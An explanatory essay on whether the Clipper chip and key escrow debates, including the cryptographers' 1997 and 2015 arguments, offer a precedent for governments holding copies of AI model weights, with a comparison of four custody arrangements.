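# Key escrow and exceptional access as a precedent for government copies of AI model weights

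## What are an escrowed key and a government copy of model weights?

Key escrow is the practice of leaving a copy of a decryption key with a third party, who releases it to the government on lawful authority. The US government proposed it for telephones in 1993 with the Clipper chip, and cryptographers have argued ever since that such a copy makes everyone who relies on encryption less secure. Governments now use the most capable AI models, some of them on classified networks, and ask developers for early access to new ones. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. An agency that stores this file becomes its custodian, responsible for keeping it safe, as an escrow agent is for a key. Whether the cryptographers' argument applies to that agency depends first on what each custodian keeps.

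### One message and a third key

Suppose Ana sends Ben the message "Meet me at noon". Her phone scrambles the text using a mathematical procedure and a key, which is a long random number. Ben's phone has the same key and uses it to reverse the scrambling. Anyone who intercepts the message sees noise instead of the readable text, called the plaintext. The procedure is usually public, since secrecy depends only on the key. A common key length is 256 bits, or 32 bytes, which allows about 10^77 different keys, far too many for anyone to try them all.

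Who else has the key depends on the service. In many messaging and e-mail systems, the company running the service has its own keys. It decrypts Ana's message on its server, then encrypts it again before sending it to Ben. A court can order that company to hand over the text. Under end-to-end encryption, only the two phones have the key. They exchange information that lets both compute the same number, the key, without ever sending it. The company can't read the message it carries, so it has no readable text to hand over.

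Key escrow gives a third party, the agent, a way to read encrypted messages. One method is to store the key itself. Under the Clipper plan, the escrowed secret was a master key for each device, a single number that gave access to everything the device encrypted. Later designs left the message keys with the users and sent a locked copy of the key with each message. Ana's phone encrypts her message with a fresh key, locks that key so that the agent's own key can open it, and attaches the result. The agent doesn't need to store anything about Ana or Ben, but its key is a master key in a wider sense than Clipper's device keys, because it opens the attachment on every message from every customer.

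The scrambling is as strong as before, but someone can now read the message from a third place, which neither Ana nor Ben controls. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998), a report by eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, describes two elements that all such systems share. The first is a mechanism outside the normal encryption and decryption by which a third party can covertly obtain the plaintext. The second is a highly sensitive secret, or a collection of them, that someone must guard for a long time. Ana's phone can delete its key when the conversation ends, but the agent has to keep the master key because deleting it would defeat its purpose.

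By then "key recovery" had become the general term for any system that guarantees a third party access to decrypted data. "Exceptional access", a term from a 1996 National Research Council report, means government access to encrypted data outside the normal use of the system.

### What is in a file of weights

The AI model behind a chatbot turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them in a very long series of steps, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training sets these numbers by adjusting them little by little until the output is good. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as "the learned parameters of trained models" and contrasts them with research know-how, which is spread over documents, conversations and people's memories. Weights are a discrete digital object that a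 company can keep on a few secured servers.

A government copy of model weights would be a large file. Developers of closed models generally don't publish their file sizes, so the size has to be estimated from an open model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) introduces a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which by the Chinese company's own account still trails the best proprietary systems. When the weights came out in July, the software developer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes. That is about four and a half bits per parameter and some fifty billion times the size of Ana's key, though the file still fits on one portable drive.

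To run the model, a thief who has the file also needs computing power and the architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, according to RAND (2024), the American research organisation. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. RAND compared a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). Both figures are now out of date, but the gap between them explains why the file is worth stealing, since a thief can run the model without paying to train it.

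An individual would struggle to get the computing power needed to run a large model, but a state or a well-funded company could get it much more easily. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a deployment guide from a widely used open-source project for running models, specifies at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 processors, while Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators for efficient service. One user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face reported getting Kimi K3 to work on sixteen older H200 chips. The system was ready 13 minutes after a cold start and produced about 17 tokens a second for a single request. A stolen closed model could be harder to run because it might lack the published instructions and supporting software that came with Kimi K3. Even with that help, the user's first choice of software failed.

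### Why the file is readable while the model runs

An owner can encrypt the weights on a disk and again while they cross a network, but to run the model, the chip has to multiply by the unencrypted numbers. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which the operator's software loads the weights into the graphics processor's memory once, at start-up, and the processor reads them again on every pass for as long as the service runs. The weights stay in memory as plaintext because decrypting them at each reading would slow the work too much. They are also stored in long, regular blocks, so someone who captures the raw bytes can work out the layers and rebuild the model. *CloakLM* cites an earlier attack, Hermes, in which an eavesdropper on the connection between the main processor and the graphics processor reconstructed a neural network without loss from the traffic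 alone.

Confidential computing is a partial remedy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes it as a layer of protection for data in use, added to encryption in storage and in transit. The hardware isolates the running program from the machine's operator and encrypts the links between chips with keys the operator never gets. In a step called attestation, it also issues a signed measurement of the software it has loaded. A developer can withhold the key to the weights until that measurement matches the approved software.

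Confidential computing now reduces performance only slightly. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same workloads with the protection on and off, on one machine with eight Nvidia B200 processors. With well-configured software, the protection reduced throughput by about 1 to 3 per cent. The loss was larger for training, at 10 to 13 per cent. Both authors work at a company called Confidential.ai, and they assumed the security guarantee held instead of testing it.

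Asad and Grunseid write that the weights stay encrypted even in the graphics processor's memory. Jain and colleagues, however, write that the hardware controls who may read that memory but leaves the contents unencrypted, so someone with physical access and the right probes could still recover them. Jain and colleagues' account looks more likely, because Asad and Grunseid's list of the places where encryption adds delay includes the data link to the processor, the command channel and the links between processors, but not the memory. The difference matters for a copy on someone else's premises, because whoever controls the premises has physical access to the hardware.

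### Four arrangements

A government can get access to a model in at least four ways, which differ in what its staff can do with the file. Running a model means asking it questions and getting answers. Altering it means changing its weights, for instance by training it further until it stops refusing certain requests.

| Arrangement | Who can run the model | Who can read the weights | Who can copy them | Who can alter them |
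|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The agency, for as long as the developer allows | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Sealed deployment | The agency, inside its own facility | No user on site, if the seal holds | No user on site, if the seal holds | The developer, by supplying a new version |
| Working copy | The agency | The agency | The agency | The agency |
| Sealed deposit | Nobody until the agreed condition is met | Nobody until then | The custodian, in encrypted form only | Nobody until then |

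Under hosted access, the model stays on machines run by the developer or its cloud provider, and the agency sends requests over a network without receiving a copy of the weights. The developer can see how much the agency uses the model, may be able to see what for, and can cut off the service. If a cloud provider hosts the model, it may also be able to read the weights, unless the developer uses something like confidential computing.

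A sealed deployment moves the machine into the government's building while the supplier keeps control of the weights. Commercial products already come close to this. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes Gemini models running on dedicated hardware that Google manages and the customer connects to a local network. Sambi (2026), a vice-president at Google, announced Gemini for the customer's own data centre, on hardware that Google supplies, under a programme that includes a fully disconnected version. The machine is meant to stay sealed, but how well the seal holds depends on the hardware protections described in the previous section and on who may open the cabinet.

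An agency with a working copy has a full set of weights and needs nobody's permission to use them. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, has noted that when anyone can download a model's weights, users can run the model on their own computers without sharing data with the developer, which also makes use and misuse harder to monitor. An intelligence agency with a working copy could likewise keep its data from the developer and would be harder to monitor, which it would probably consider an advantage.

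Of the four arrangements, the sealed deposit is closest to escrow in the ordinary legal sense. Someone stores an encrypted copy of the weights, which nobody uses, and the key is kept elsewhere, perhaps split among several holders, until an agreed event such as the developer's collapse. Abelson and colleagues suggested a simpler version, in which a firm with encrypted archives might do best to keep its backup keys in a bank safe deposit box. They added that a demand for near-real-time access would rule this out, and US rules at the time required keys within two hours. A sealed deposit works only when nobody needs the contents quickly, so an agency that wants to use a model every day needs one of the other three arrangements.

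Public statements rarely distinguish among those three. Tim Kosiba, deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, told an audience in summer 2026, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* noted that "access" might cover a service under the company's control, a version inside a government environment, or access for security testing. A version inside a government environment could be a sealed deployment or a working copy. The executive order behind the NSA's new role, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government "access to covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before wider release, with protections against leaks and insiders, but it does not define access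 or mention weights. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently "provide" the Commerce Department's AI testing centre with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. A developer could do all of that by opening a connection to the model or by delivering a file.

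### Two claims about everyone's security

Opponents of key escrow often argue that a government key weakens everyone's security. It helps to separate the two claims in this argument before asking whether it also applies to a government copy of model weights.

The first claim is about how likely a breach is. Abelson and colleagues argued that any key recovery system adds a "new and vulnerable path" to data and gathers the means of decryption into "high-value targets" for criminals and other attackers.

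Abelson and colleagues compared a recovery agent with a certification authority, a body that vouches for people's identities online, to show who is harmed when each is breached. If the authority loses its secret key, the direct damage is that a thief can forge its certificates. If the recovery agent loses its secrets, every user of that agent may have their own secrets exposed, including people who had no part in the breach and may not have known that the agent existed.

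With key escrow, a greater chance of theft weakens everyone's security, because the escrowed keys decrypt the public's own messages. Model weights don't decrypt messages, so if a thief took an agency's working copy, Ana's note to Ben would be as secret as before. The developer would lose control of an expensive product, but Ana would be harmed only if the thief then used the model against her, her bank or her hospital. A government copy might therefore make theft more likely without weakening everyone's security in the cryptographers' sense. But if the model is dangerous enough in the wrong hands, even a small added chance of theft might put a great many people at risk in other ways.

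## How did the Clipper chip work, and why was it abandoned?

In 1992 AT&T announced a small box that encrypted ordinary telephone calls. It plugged in between the phone's handset and base, and anyone tapping a call between two such boxes would hear only noise. Matt Blaze, then a new researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the US government feared criminals would use the box to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly designed an encryption chip that left the government a way to decrypt calls, and AT&T agreed to rebuild its box around the chip in return for a sizeable government order. The Clinton administration announced the chip, called Clipper, in April 1993, and the Commerce Department adopted the design as a voluntary federal standard in February 1994.

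### Inside one call

Suppose Ana calls Ben, and each has one of the rebuilt boxes. They press a button, and the boxes agree on an 80-bit session key for that call alone. The chips then encrypt the digitised speech with Skipjack, an NSA cipher. Its key was 24 bits longer than that of DES, the federal standard at the time, so it had about 17 million times as many possible keys.

The government kept Skipjack secret. *Key Escrowing Today*, a September 1994 article by Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid, explains that a public design would have let anyone build a compatible product that used the government's strong cipher but left out the government's access. The secrecy had little to do with protecting the calls, according to the article. Both knew the system well, Smid as manager of the escrow programme and Denning as one of five outside experts who reviewed it.

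Each chip's escrowed master key, called the unit key, was 80 bits long and encrypted a copy of each session key, not the speech itself. A contractor wrote the unit keys onto the chips in a vault, at up to 120 chips an hour, while officers from two federal agencies watched. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and a computing division of the Treasury. Each agency kept half of every key.

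The halves came from an operation called exclusive-or, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. For example, if the unit key were 1011, the computer might pick 0110 at random as the first half. It would then calculate the second half, 1101, so that combining the two gives 1011. Someone who steals only the first half learns nothing about the key, because every four-digit key is still possible. The agencies stored their halves, encrypted once more, on floppy disks in safes that took two people to open.

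Before any speech is transmitted, Ana's chip sends Ben's a 128-bit string called the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF. It contains her chip's 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit session key encrypted with the unit key, and a 16-bit checksum, which is a number computed from the rest of the field, the session key and some other data about the call. Her chip encrypts the whole string with a "family key" that all compatible chips share. Ben's chip decrypts the string and recalculates the checksum. If the result doesn't match, his chip does not decrypt the call.

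### From a wiretap to a readable call

An agent with a court order to tap Ana's line needed help from both agencies. Denning and Smid describe the procedure as it stood in 1994:

1. The telephone company passes the call to a monitoring site. There the agent runs it through a special computer, the decrypt processor, which has the family key. The computer opens the outer layer of the LEAF and displays the serial number of Ana's chip.
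2. The agent sends both agencies a certificate with that serial number, the legal authority for the wiretap and its duration, and the serial number of the decrypt processor. A government attorney confirms that the wiretap is lawful.
3. Two officers from each agency open the safe, copy their half of Ana's unit key to a fresh disk and carry it to the monitoring site by hand.
4. The decrypt processor joins the halves, unlocks the session key and decrypts both sides of the conversation.
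5. When the authority for the wiretap runs out, the agent erases the unit key and sends both agencies confirmation.

A planned electronic version was meant to do all this within two hours. Denning and Smid list many safeguards against theft and abuse, but say they haven't assessed how well the safeguards work.

During the public consultation, an industry organisation objected that disclosing a device's unit key would expose all its past and future calls. In *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), NIST answered that escrow procedures should control the use of unit keys, and that later chips could include technical limits. So once an agent had Ana's key, only the erasure in the fifth step protected her other calls. In *It Came From Planet Clipper* (1996), the law professor Froomkin adds that the procedures had no specific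 basis in legislation and that the government could change them, perhaps without telling the public.

### Blaze's forged access field

The NSA lent Blaze a prototype of a related product, a plug-in computer card for encrypting e-mail and files, and agreed that he could publish whatever he found. He wanted to know what stopped people from using Skipjack without giving the government its copy of the session key. Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, showed that only the checksum stopped them. Ben's chip knows the session key but not Ana's unit key, so it can't tell whether the locked copy in the LEAF is genuine.

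A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit string has one chance in 65,536 of passing as a valid LEAF. Ana's own card has the same test built in as Ben's, so her computer can feed it random strings until it accepts one, and then send that one to Ben. An agent who opens the forged LEAF finds random digits in place of the serial number and the locked session key, and so has no serial number to take to the escrow agencies.

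Blaze's equipment needed about 38 thousandths of a second per guess. At 65,536 guesses, the attack took about 42 minutes on average, according to the final paper of August 1994. A
May draft gave 28 minutes, and NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* quotes that earlier figure. Either is far too long to wait for a telephone call to connect. AT&T's box was also safe from the attack because it had no outside connection for testing guesses and timed out if a valid LEAF didn't arrive quickly. The delay mattered much less for e-mail and stored files, and sixty cards working in parallel would cut it to under 45 seconds. Blaze built the forgery into a file-encryption program, which otherwise worked just like the version without it.

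If two people both wanted to keep the government out, they didn't need to guess a valid Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF). The recipient's card could generate a LEAF for itself and accept it, so the sender never had to send one.

Denning and Smid replied that production cards would pause or lock after too many bad guesses. Blaze had considered this and thought it risky, because an enemy who could inject noise into the line could lock an innocent user's card. He preferred a longer checksum, but the 128-bit field had no room for one, and lengthening the field would have meant re-engineering much of the system.

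Blaze's attack let users escape the government's access, but it didn't help an outsider read anyone's calls, as Blaze wrote and NIST repeated. If anything, he noted, a forged LEAF made a user safer by removing one place to attack. NIST also conceded that government researchers had always known a determined user could defeat the feature, and that such a person would more likely use a different product or encrypt the message twice. By the government's own account, then, Clipper would catch only people who hadn't tried to avoid it. When members of the public made the same point about criminals, NIST replied that the administration meant to encourage widespread use of escrowed devices.

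### Few buyers and a second attempt

The Clipper chip was never widely used. The Commerce Department had received comments on the standard from 22 government bodies, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals, and nearly all of those from industry and individuals opposed it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had collected and forwarded 225 of these opinions, so they weren't all independent. AT&T was the only company to bring out a full product, at more than $1,000 a box. The FBI bought about 9,000 to get the market started, but few other customers followed. Froomkin, writing in 1996, already treated the chip as a failure because the public had refused to buy or use it.

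Blaze later gave an economic reason for Clipper's failure. By the 1990s, ordinary software could encrypt messages at almost no extra cost, while Clipper required a special chip. He thought buyers would have refused Clipper even if his attack had never worked.

The government had no law that could force Americans to use escrowed encryption, but it controlled exports. Strong encryption legally counted as a munition. The State Department readily released products with keys of up to 40 bits and generally refused anything stronger, apart from favoured uses such as banking. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, compared with about a trillion trillion for a Skipjack key. Americans could use encryption of any strength at home, but many software companies didn't want to maintain two versions of a product, so they sold the weak one everywhere, including in the United States.

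Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to examine the policy. The council's 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, concluded that widespread encryption was inevitable and would do more good than harm (Jarvis and Martin, *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Royal Holloway, University of London, 2024). The council advised that no law should bar any form of encryption within the country and that the government should relax export controls gradually but not abolish them.

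In July 1996 the administration proposed that trusted private companies could hold the keys in place of federal agencies, and it now favoured the term "key recovery". That October Vice-President Al Gore announced that a company could export 56-bit encryption after a single review if it promised to build key recovery into future products. The licences would last six months at a time, and a company that made no progress could lose its licence. After two years, any exported encryption over 40 bits would need key recovery.

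Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to develop key recovery products, and it grew to more than fifty members. It is hard to say how many of them sincerely supported the effort. Jim Bidzos, head of the encryption company RSA Data Security, joined and within a year was attacking key recovery in the *New York Times*. He later recalled that some members wanted to help and others just didn't want to say no to the government.

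As late as September 1997, the Department of Justice told Congress that it expected market forces to make key recovery the industry standard, and it opposed a House bill to lift export controls on strong encryption. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* says the link between strong encryption and key recovery ended in 1998. By 2000, companies could export mass-market products with strong encryption without a special licence. NIST did not withdraw the Clipper standard itself until October 2015.

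### Why the policy ended

The Clipper chip failed because hardly anyone bought it, which seems explanation enough. The key escrow policy failed several years later, for reasons that are harder to explain.

Jarvis and Martin approached 55 people about Clipper and interviewed the eleven who agreed, in early 2021. They also used court records, press reports and private papers. They concluded that industry's decisive argument was that foreign customers would refuse American products to which the US government had a key, and would buy from someone else. Bidzos, unsurprisingly, thought the lobbying had made the difference. Officials who had worked on the policy agreed, which is stronger evidence. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department,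 remembered everyone understanding that the scheme couldn't work if companies didn't want it to.

Blaze's attack does not explain the timing well, since he published it in 1994 and the government was still promoting key recovery in 1997. None of the eleven named it as the deciding factor. Broader technical criticism may have had more influence. Jim Dempsey, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, said the 1997 report by Abelson, Blaze and others stopped the government from saying that it knew what it was doing. But his organisation had coordinated that report, with funding from industry, so the technical case is hard to separate from the commercial one. Jarvis and Martin give the technical arguments a minor role at most. They suggest that officials could accept that escrow created a weakness and still think the access was worth it.

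In an earlier study, published in 2003, Pednekar-Magal and Shields argued that the White House retreated because Congress was about to act. Members introduced bills on both sides, but none became law, and the people Jarvis and Martin interviewed didn't consider Congress decisive. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, called court rulings the main cause of the retreat. A federal judge in California had held that encryption source code is constitutionally protected speech, but a judge in Washington had thrown out a similar claim, and the California case was still under appeal. McConnell said that these cases were never treated as material in the policy papers he sent to senior officials and the president.

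Foreign opposition is hard to count as a separate cause because industry's argument depended on it. In May 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, declined to endorse key escrow, and in October the European Commission rejected it. American companies could then say that even allies didn't want the product. It is unclear whether foreign customers would have refused to buy products with escrow, as industry claimed. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer in the Clipper years, said that nobody had looked closely at the claim, and that a company could have left its Turkish customers' keys in Turkey, under Turkish court orders. In 1993 a trade association had counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones, which shows that buyers had alternatives but not that escrow would have made them switch.

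The commercial explanation is still the best supported of these, but it rests largely on what eleven people remembered more than twenty years later. None of them had been on the staff of the FBI, the agency that pushed hardest for access, although one of them, Denning, had advised it.

### What kind of precedent it is

No theft of Clipper's escrowed keys has come to light, but that is weak evidence that they were well guarded. By September 1994 the agencies holding them had not yet released any for a real wiretap, and the keys never protected much that a foreign spy would want. If Clipper phones had become standard in American business, spies would have had good reason to mount a serious attack on the safes. Clipper's history therefore doesn't settle whether a government can guard such a secret, and on that point it supports neither side of the argument about model weights.

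Clipper shows how a plan for government access can fail before anyone attacks it. It needed millions of buyers, who were free to choose something else. An agency that wants a copy of model weights needs the consent of only a few developers, and the public has no comparable chance to refuse. Developers could still fear losing foreign customers, since a company abroad might distrust a developer that supplies the NSA. But that company would have less reason for distrust than Clipper's foreign customers had, because its own messages would stay secret.

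The chip itself may be the closer parallel for a sealed deployment. Clipper put two government secrets, the cipher and the family key, inside hardware that anyone could buy and take apart. NIST estimated that the protection would hold for one to four years against specialised laboratories spending $1 million to $4 million. A sealed deployment reverses the roles, because the developer's secret is in hardware on the government's premises, and a national intelligence agency can spend far more than that to open it.

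## What exactly did the cryptographers argue in 1997 and 2015?

In May 1997, while the US government was still promoting key recovery, Abelson and colleagues published a report on what it would take to give police access to encrypted data everywhere. It grew out of a meeting that January at Sun Microsystems. Its eleven authors included Blaze, who had forged Clipper's access field three years earlier, and Whitfield Diffie, who co-invented public-key cryptography. They assessed only the technical risks and costs, and left others to decide whether the benefit to the police would justify them.

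All eleven returned to the subject in July 2015, with four new colleagues. Apple, Google and WhatsApp had announced that they would encrypt people's data by default, and officials wanted access to it. James Comey, the FBI's director, asked for a "front door" with clear legal rules. David Cameron, Britain's prime minister, said the country must not allow a means of communication that the state couldn't read even with a warrant. The group's reply, *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), called such proposals "unworkable in practice". A journal published a revised version that November. Monteiro (2026), in *Security Is Not Enough*, counts both reports as part of the canon of the encryption debate.

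Neither report numbers its premises, but the argument they share has roughly these steps:

1. If a third party is to read encrypted data on demand, someone other than the owner must keep a secret that opens it, for as long as the government may ask.
2. Anyone who steals or misuses that secret can read whatever the government could have read with it.
3. Governments want access without the owner's knowledge, to nearly all encrypted data, within hours. Those demands remove many of the usual safeguards for such a secret.
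4. Access of this kind also undoes two protections that modern encryption gives: forward secrecy, which keeps old messages safe after a theft, and authenticated encryption, which prevents forgery.
5. A system that serves thousands of agencies and products will be too complex for anyone to make it reliably secure.
6. Governments have no agreed way to decide which of them gets access to whose data.
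7. No government has published a specification detailed enough to show how it would overcome these problems.

The cryptographers concluded that requiring such access everywhere would make users of encryption much less secure, and that legislators should refuse to require it, at least until someone produces a concrete design and answers the objections. Most of these arguments were already in the 1997 report. The 2015 paper added the point about forgery, the emphasis on jurisdiction and the demand for a specification.

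### A secret that someone has to keep

Abelson and colleagues stressed in 1997 that key escrow needs a long-lived secret whatever the design. The need remains whether an agent hands over keys or only decrypts single messages on request, and whether one agency or hundreds of companies run the system.

Changing the design mostly shifts the risk. A system in which the agent holds one key that opens every message is fairly easy to check, but it is among the worst designs if someone steals that key. Several commercial products of the time worked almost exactly this way. An agent with a separate key for each user would lose less in one theft, but it would have to create, deliver and guard many keys. Splitting a key between two agents at least doubles the cost. The halves also have to be combined when the police need them, and after that someone could steal the whole key.

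Even without a theft, someone on the agent's staff might sell the secret or give in to blackmail, and a national police agency might use its access to help its own country's companies. An outsider might trick the agent by posing as a police officer. Identity papers are easy to forge, so the agent would have to rely on electronic signatures, which depend on their own secret keys. If the recovery system stored those keys too, a thief could steal one officer's signature key and use it to forge requests for other people's keys.

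### What the three demands add

In the 1998 edition of their report, Abelson and colleagues conceded that small recovery systems are "not difficult to design and implement" and that many organisations already had ways to recover their own data. In 2015 they added that escrow works "tolerably well" for companies, which often keep spare keys to their employees' laptops.

A company's own key recovery system is fairly safe, partly because the manager who releases a key usually knows the person asking for it. The employee also knows about the release and can object if something looks wrong, and waiting until morning seldom matters. The authors named three government demands that take these safeguards away.

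Police want to read a suspect's messages without the suspect finding out, so the escrow agent can't tell the key's owner about a request, although the owner is the person most likely to spot a false one. Even a company that held its own keys would have had to hide each release from the people the keys belonged to.

Another is universal adoption, because key recovery helps the police only if it covers most encrypted data, whether or not users want it. In 1997 the authors counted more than 800 encryption products and over 17,000 American law enforcement agencies that might ask for keys. They expected about 100 million Internet users by 2000, and hundreds of billions of keys for single calls, messages and files. Many of those keys would protect live connections, for which users don't need a spare key. If Ana's phone loses the key to a call with Ben, the two phones immediately set up a new one.

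The third demand is speed. US rules set a two-hour limit, day or night, and a British proposal allowed only one hour. In that time the agent would have to confirm who was asking, whether the court order was genuine, whose data it covered and for which dates. It would then have to recover the key or the text, send it securely and record what it had done. An agent that doubted any part of a request might not have time to resolve the doubt. The authors thought few systems, if any, could work securely on such a scale even with a day for each request.

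"Keys Under Doormats" (2015) went further than the 1997 report, arguing that rapid access would make it impractical to keep keys offline or split them among several holders. That seems too strong as a general rule. Clipper's planners had intended to release split keys within two hours, though they never had to do so for millions of users, and the 1997 report had described splitting as costly rather than impractical.

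### What one stolen key opens

Forward secrecy means using a fresh key for each session and deleting it afterwards. Suppose Ana sends Ben 20 messages a day for three years, 21,900 in all, while a spy records the encrypted traffic. The spy then steals a key, and nobody notices for ten days, during which Ana sends another 200 messages.

In an older system without forward secrecy, Ana's phone encrypts the key to each message so that Ben's long-term private key can decrypt it. A spy who steals that private key can read everything she ever sent him. With forward secrecy, the phones agree on a new key for each message, delete it after use, and use their long-term keys only to prove their identities. A spy who steals Ben's long-term key can't use it to read old messages. It might help the spy impersonate Ben, but only by interfering in each new exchange as it happens.

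With escrow added to the newer system, each message carries a copy of its key, locked for the agent. Both phones still delete their own copies, but this no longer protects the messages, because the agent's key can unlock the attached copies.

| What the spy steals | Ana's 21,900 earlier messages | Her 200 messages before anyone notices | Recorded messages between other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's long-term key, without forward secrecy | All | All | None |
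| Ben's long-term key, with forward secrecy | None | Only those the spy interferes with live | None |
| The agent's key, with escrow | All | All | All |

The key contains no messages, so the spy also needs the recordings. But the damage to any recorded messages is permanent, because the agent can't protect them by switching to a new key.

An agent could reduce the loss by changing its key every month and destroying each one after a year. The theft would then expose about 7,300 of Ana's earlier messages instead of 21,900. Abelson and colleagues made the general point that if police need to look back one year, one year's data is at risk. They concluded that all known methods of third-party escrow are incompatible with forward secrecy. The conflict arises mainly because police want to read past messages. If they only wanted to read a suspect's messages from the day of the warrant onwards, the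 phones could in principle still delete the keys to earlier ones. But a route that lets police listen in real time would also make it easier for an intruder to do so.

According to Monteiro, access to messages is a harder problem than access to stored files, partly because of forward secrecy. Another reason is that a design for locked phones can require the police to physically have the phone, but they usually want to intercept messages from a distance. A working group that included people with police and intelligence experience thought access to stored data deserved more discussion, but it found no reasonably promising approach for messages in transit.

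### Forged messages

Messaging programs often use authenticated encryption, in which the same temporary key both hides the text and proves that nobody has altered it. Someone who obtains the key to read a conversation can therefore also forge messages in it. An agent could change Ana's message from "Meet me at noon" to "Meet me at midnight", and Ben's phone would accept it as hers. The danger comes mainly from access in real time, because Ben's phone stops accepting the key when the session ends.

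Designers could avoid this by returning to the methods of the 1990s, which used one key for encryption and another for authentication, and giving the agent only the encryption key. Abelson and colleagues objected that this would double the computing work and give programmers more chances to make mistakes. These drawbacks are much smaller than the loss of forward secrecy, which no known design avoided.

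### Complexity and concentrated targets

The cryptographers had thought the system too large in 1997, and by 2015 it would have been far larger. Hundreds of thousands of developers would have had to build access into their products. Each new feature can interact with others in unexpected ways, and because the police would use the access features in secret, they would be harder to test.

Abelson and colleagues cited flaws in ordinary encryption software as evidence. About two-thirds of websites used OpenSSL to encrypt their connections. One missing check in it went unnoticed for two years and left 17 per cent of all websites open to data theft. Other flaws went back to the export controls of the 1990s. Website operators still supported the weakened encryption of that period so that visitors with old software could connect.

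The missing check shows only that encryption software is hard to write. The export-control flaws are better evidence, because a government policy caused them and they remained for some fifteen years after it ended. Clipper's flaws, which the cryptographers cited in 1997, are weaker evidence because, as Monteiro notes, nobody ever found one that exposed encrypted data. The cryptographers had more direct evidence in the wiretapping systems that intruders had already used against their owners, including one in Greece.

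Giving the police access to a locked phone is also difficult, even though they already have the device. The phone encrypts its storage with a random key, then encrypts that key with another one derived from the owner's passcode. To let the police in, the manufacturer would have to encrypt a second copy of the storage key with an extra key, held either by itself or by the police. If the manufacturer holds the extra key, it has to recognise genuine requests from thousands of agencies and make sure that each agency lawfully has the phone in question. If the police hold it, the manufacturer has to know whose keys to install and how to replace them after a theft. An FBI key in every phone sold in America would not open a foreign visitor's phone, which terrorism investigators are likely to want to search.

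"Keys Under Doormats" (2015) argued that whoever keeps the keys becomes a target. It cited the recent theft of US government personnel records, in which many agencies had relied on one insecure office. The paper also applied its analysis to systems with no key, such as an automatic police connection to a social network's unencrypted records, where an intruder who took over the connection would see what the police see. The argument therefore covers any permanent route to valuable data that the owner doesn't control, so it might cover model weights too, although they aren't keys.

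### Whose police?

"Keys Under Doormats", published in July 2015, said that jurisdiction (in the journal version, "the complexities of legal jurisdiction") might be the greatest obstacle to exceptional access. A British company whose messaging program has users in China might have to give the Chinese police access. French and German organisations might not use a product that the US government could open if they could buy a local one that it couldn't. It was also unclear whether any escrow agent could satisfy both the US and Chinese governments.

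Enforcement raises the same problem. American criminals could buy their software from a country that didn't cooperate, such as Russia. To stop them, the US government might have to block uncertified programs at the border, as China blocks Tor, a network for anonymous browsing.

These objections are about politics and trade, so they would remain even if someone invented a perfectly secure escrow system. The one about French and German customers is close to the commercial argument that did much to defeat key escrow in the 1990s.

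### Logic, judgement and a missing specification

Two points in the argument are true by logic. A mathematical procedure works the same whether or not the person using the key has a warrant, so anyone who obtains everything the agent uses to decrypt Ana's messages can decrypt them too. And an old message can be decrypted only if someone has kept the means to do it. Better engineering won't change either point, but neither point shows how likely a theft is.

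The cryptographers' view of how likely theft was rested on an engineering judgement about what their field could do at the time. In 1997 they called a secure system on the required scale "beyond the experience and current competency of the field". That scale meant thousands of agents, tens of thousands of police agencies around the world and millions of users. Their judgement doesn't automatically apply to one custodian with one file, so anyone who thinks that arrangement is unsafe has to make a separate case.

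Others have doubted how much the cryptographers proved. In *Encryption and Surveillance* (Communications of the ACM, 2019), the Yale computer scientist Joan Feigenbaum opposed any requirement for access at that time, but wrote that nobody had shown that every useful form of it creates unacceptable risk. Cryptographers sometimes find that they can't achieve a goal in its most general form but can achieve a weaker version that is still useful. Rozenshtein (2019), a legal scholar, called the experts' consensus a strong hypothesis that nobody should yet treat as conclusive, partly because hostility to government may discourage researchers from studying the subject. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer admired by privacy campaigners, told a 2016 conference that working on police access seemed to be "a kind of a taboo".

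Researchers have since proposed several designs, but according to Monteiro, people with very different views on access agree that none is yet fit for use on billions of phones. The engineering judgement therefore still holds in 2026, though a good enough design could overturn it.

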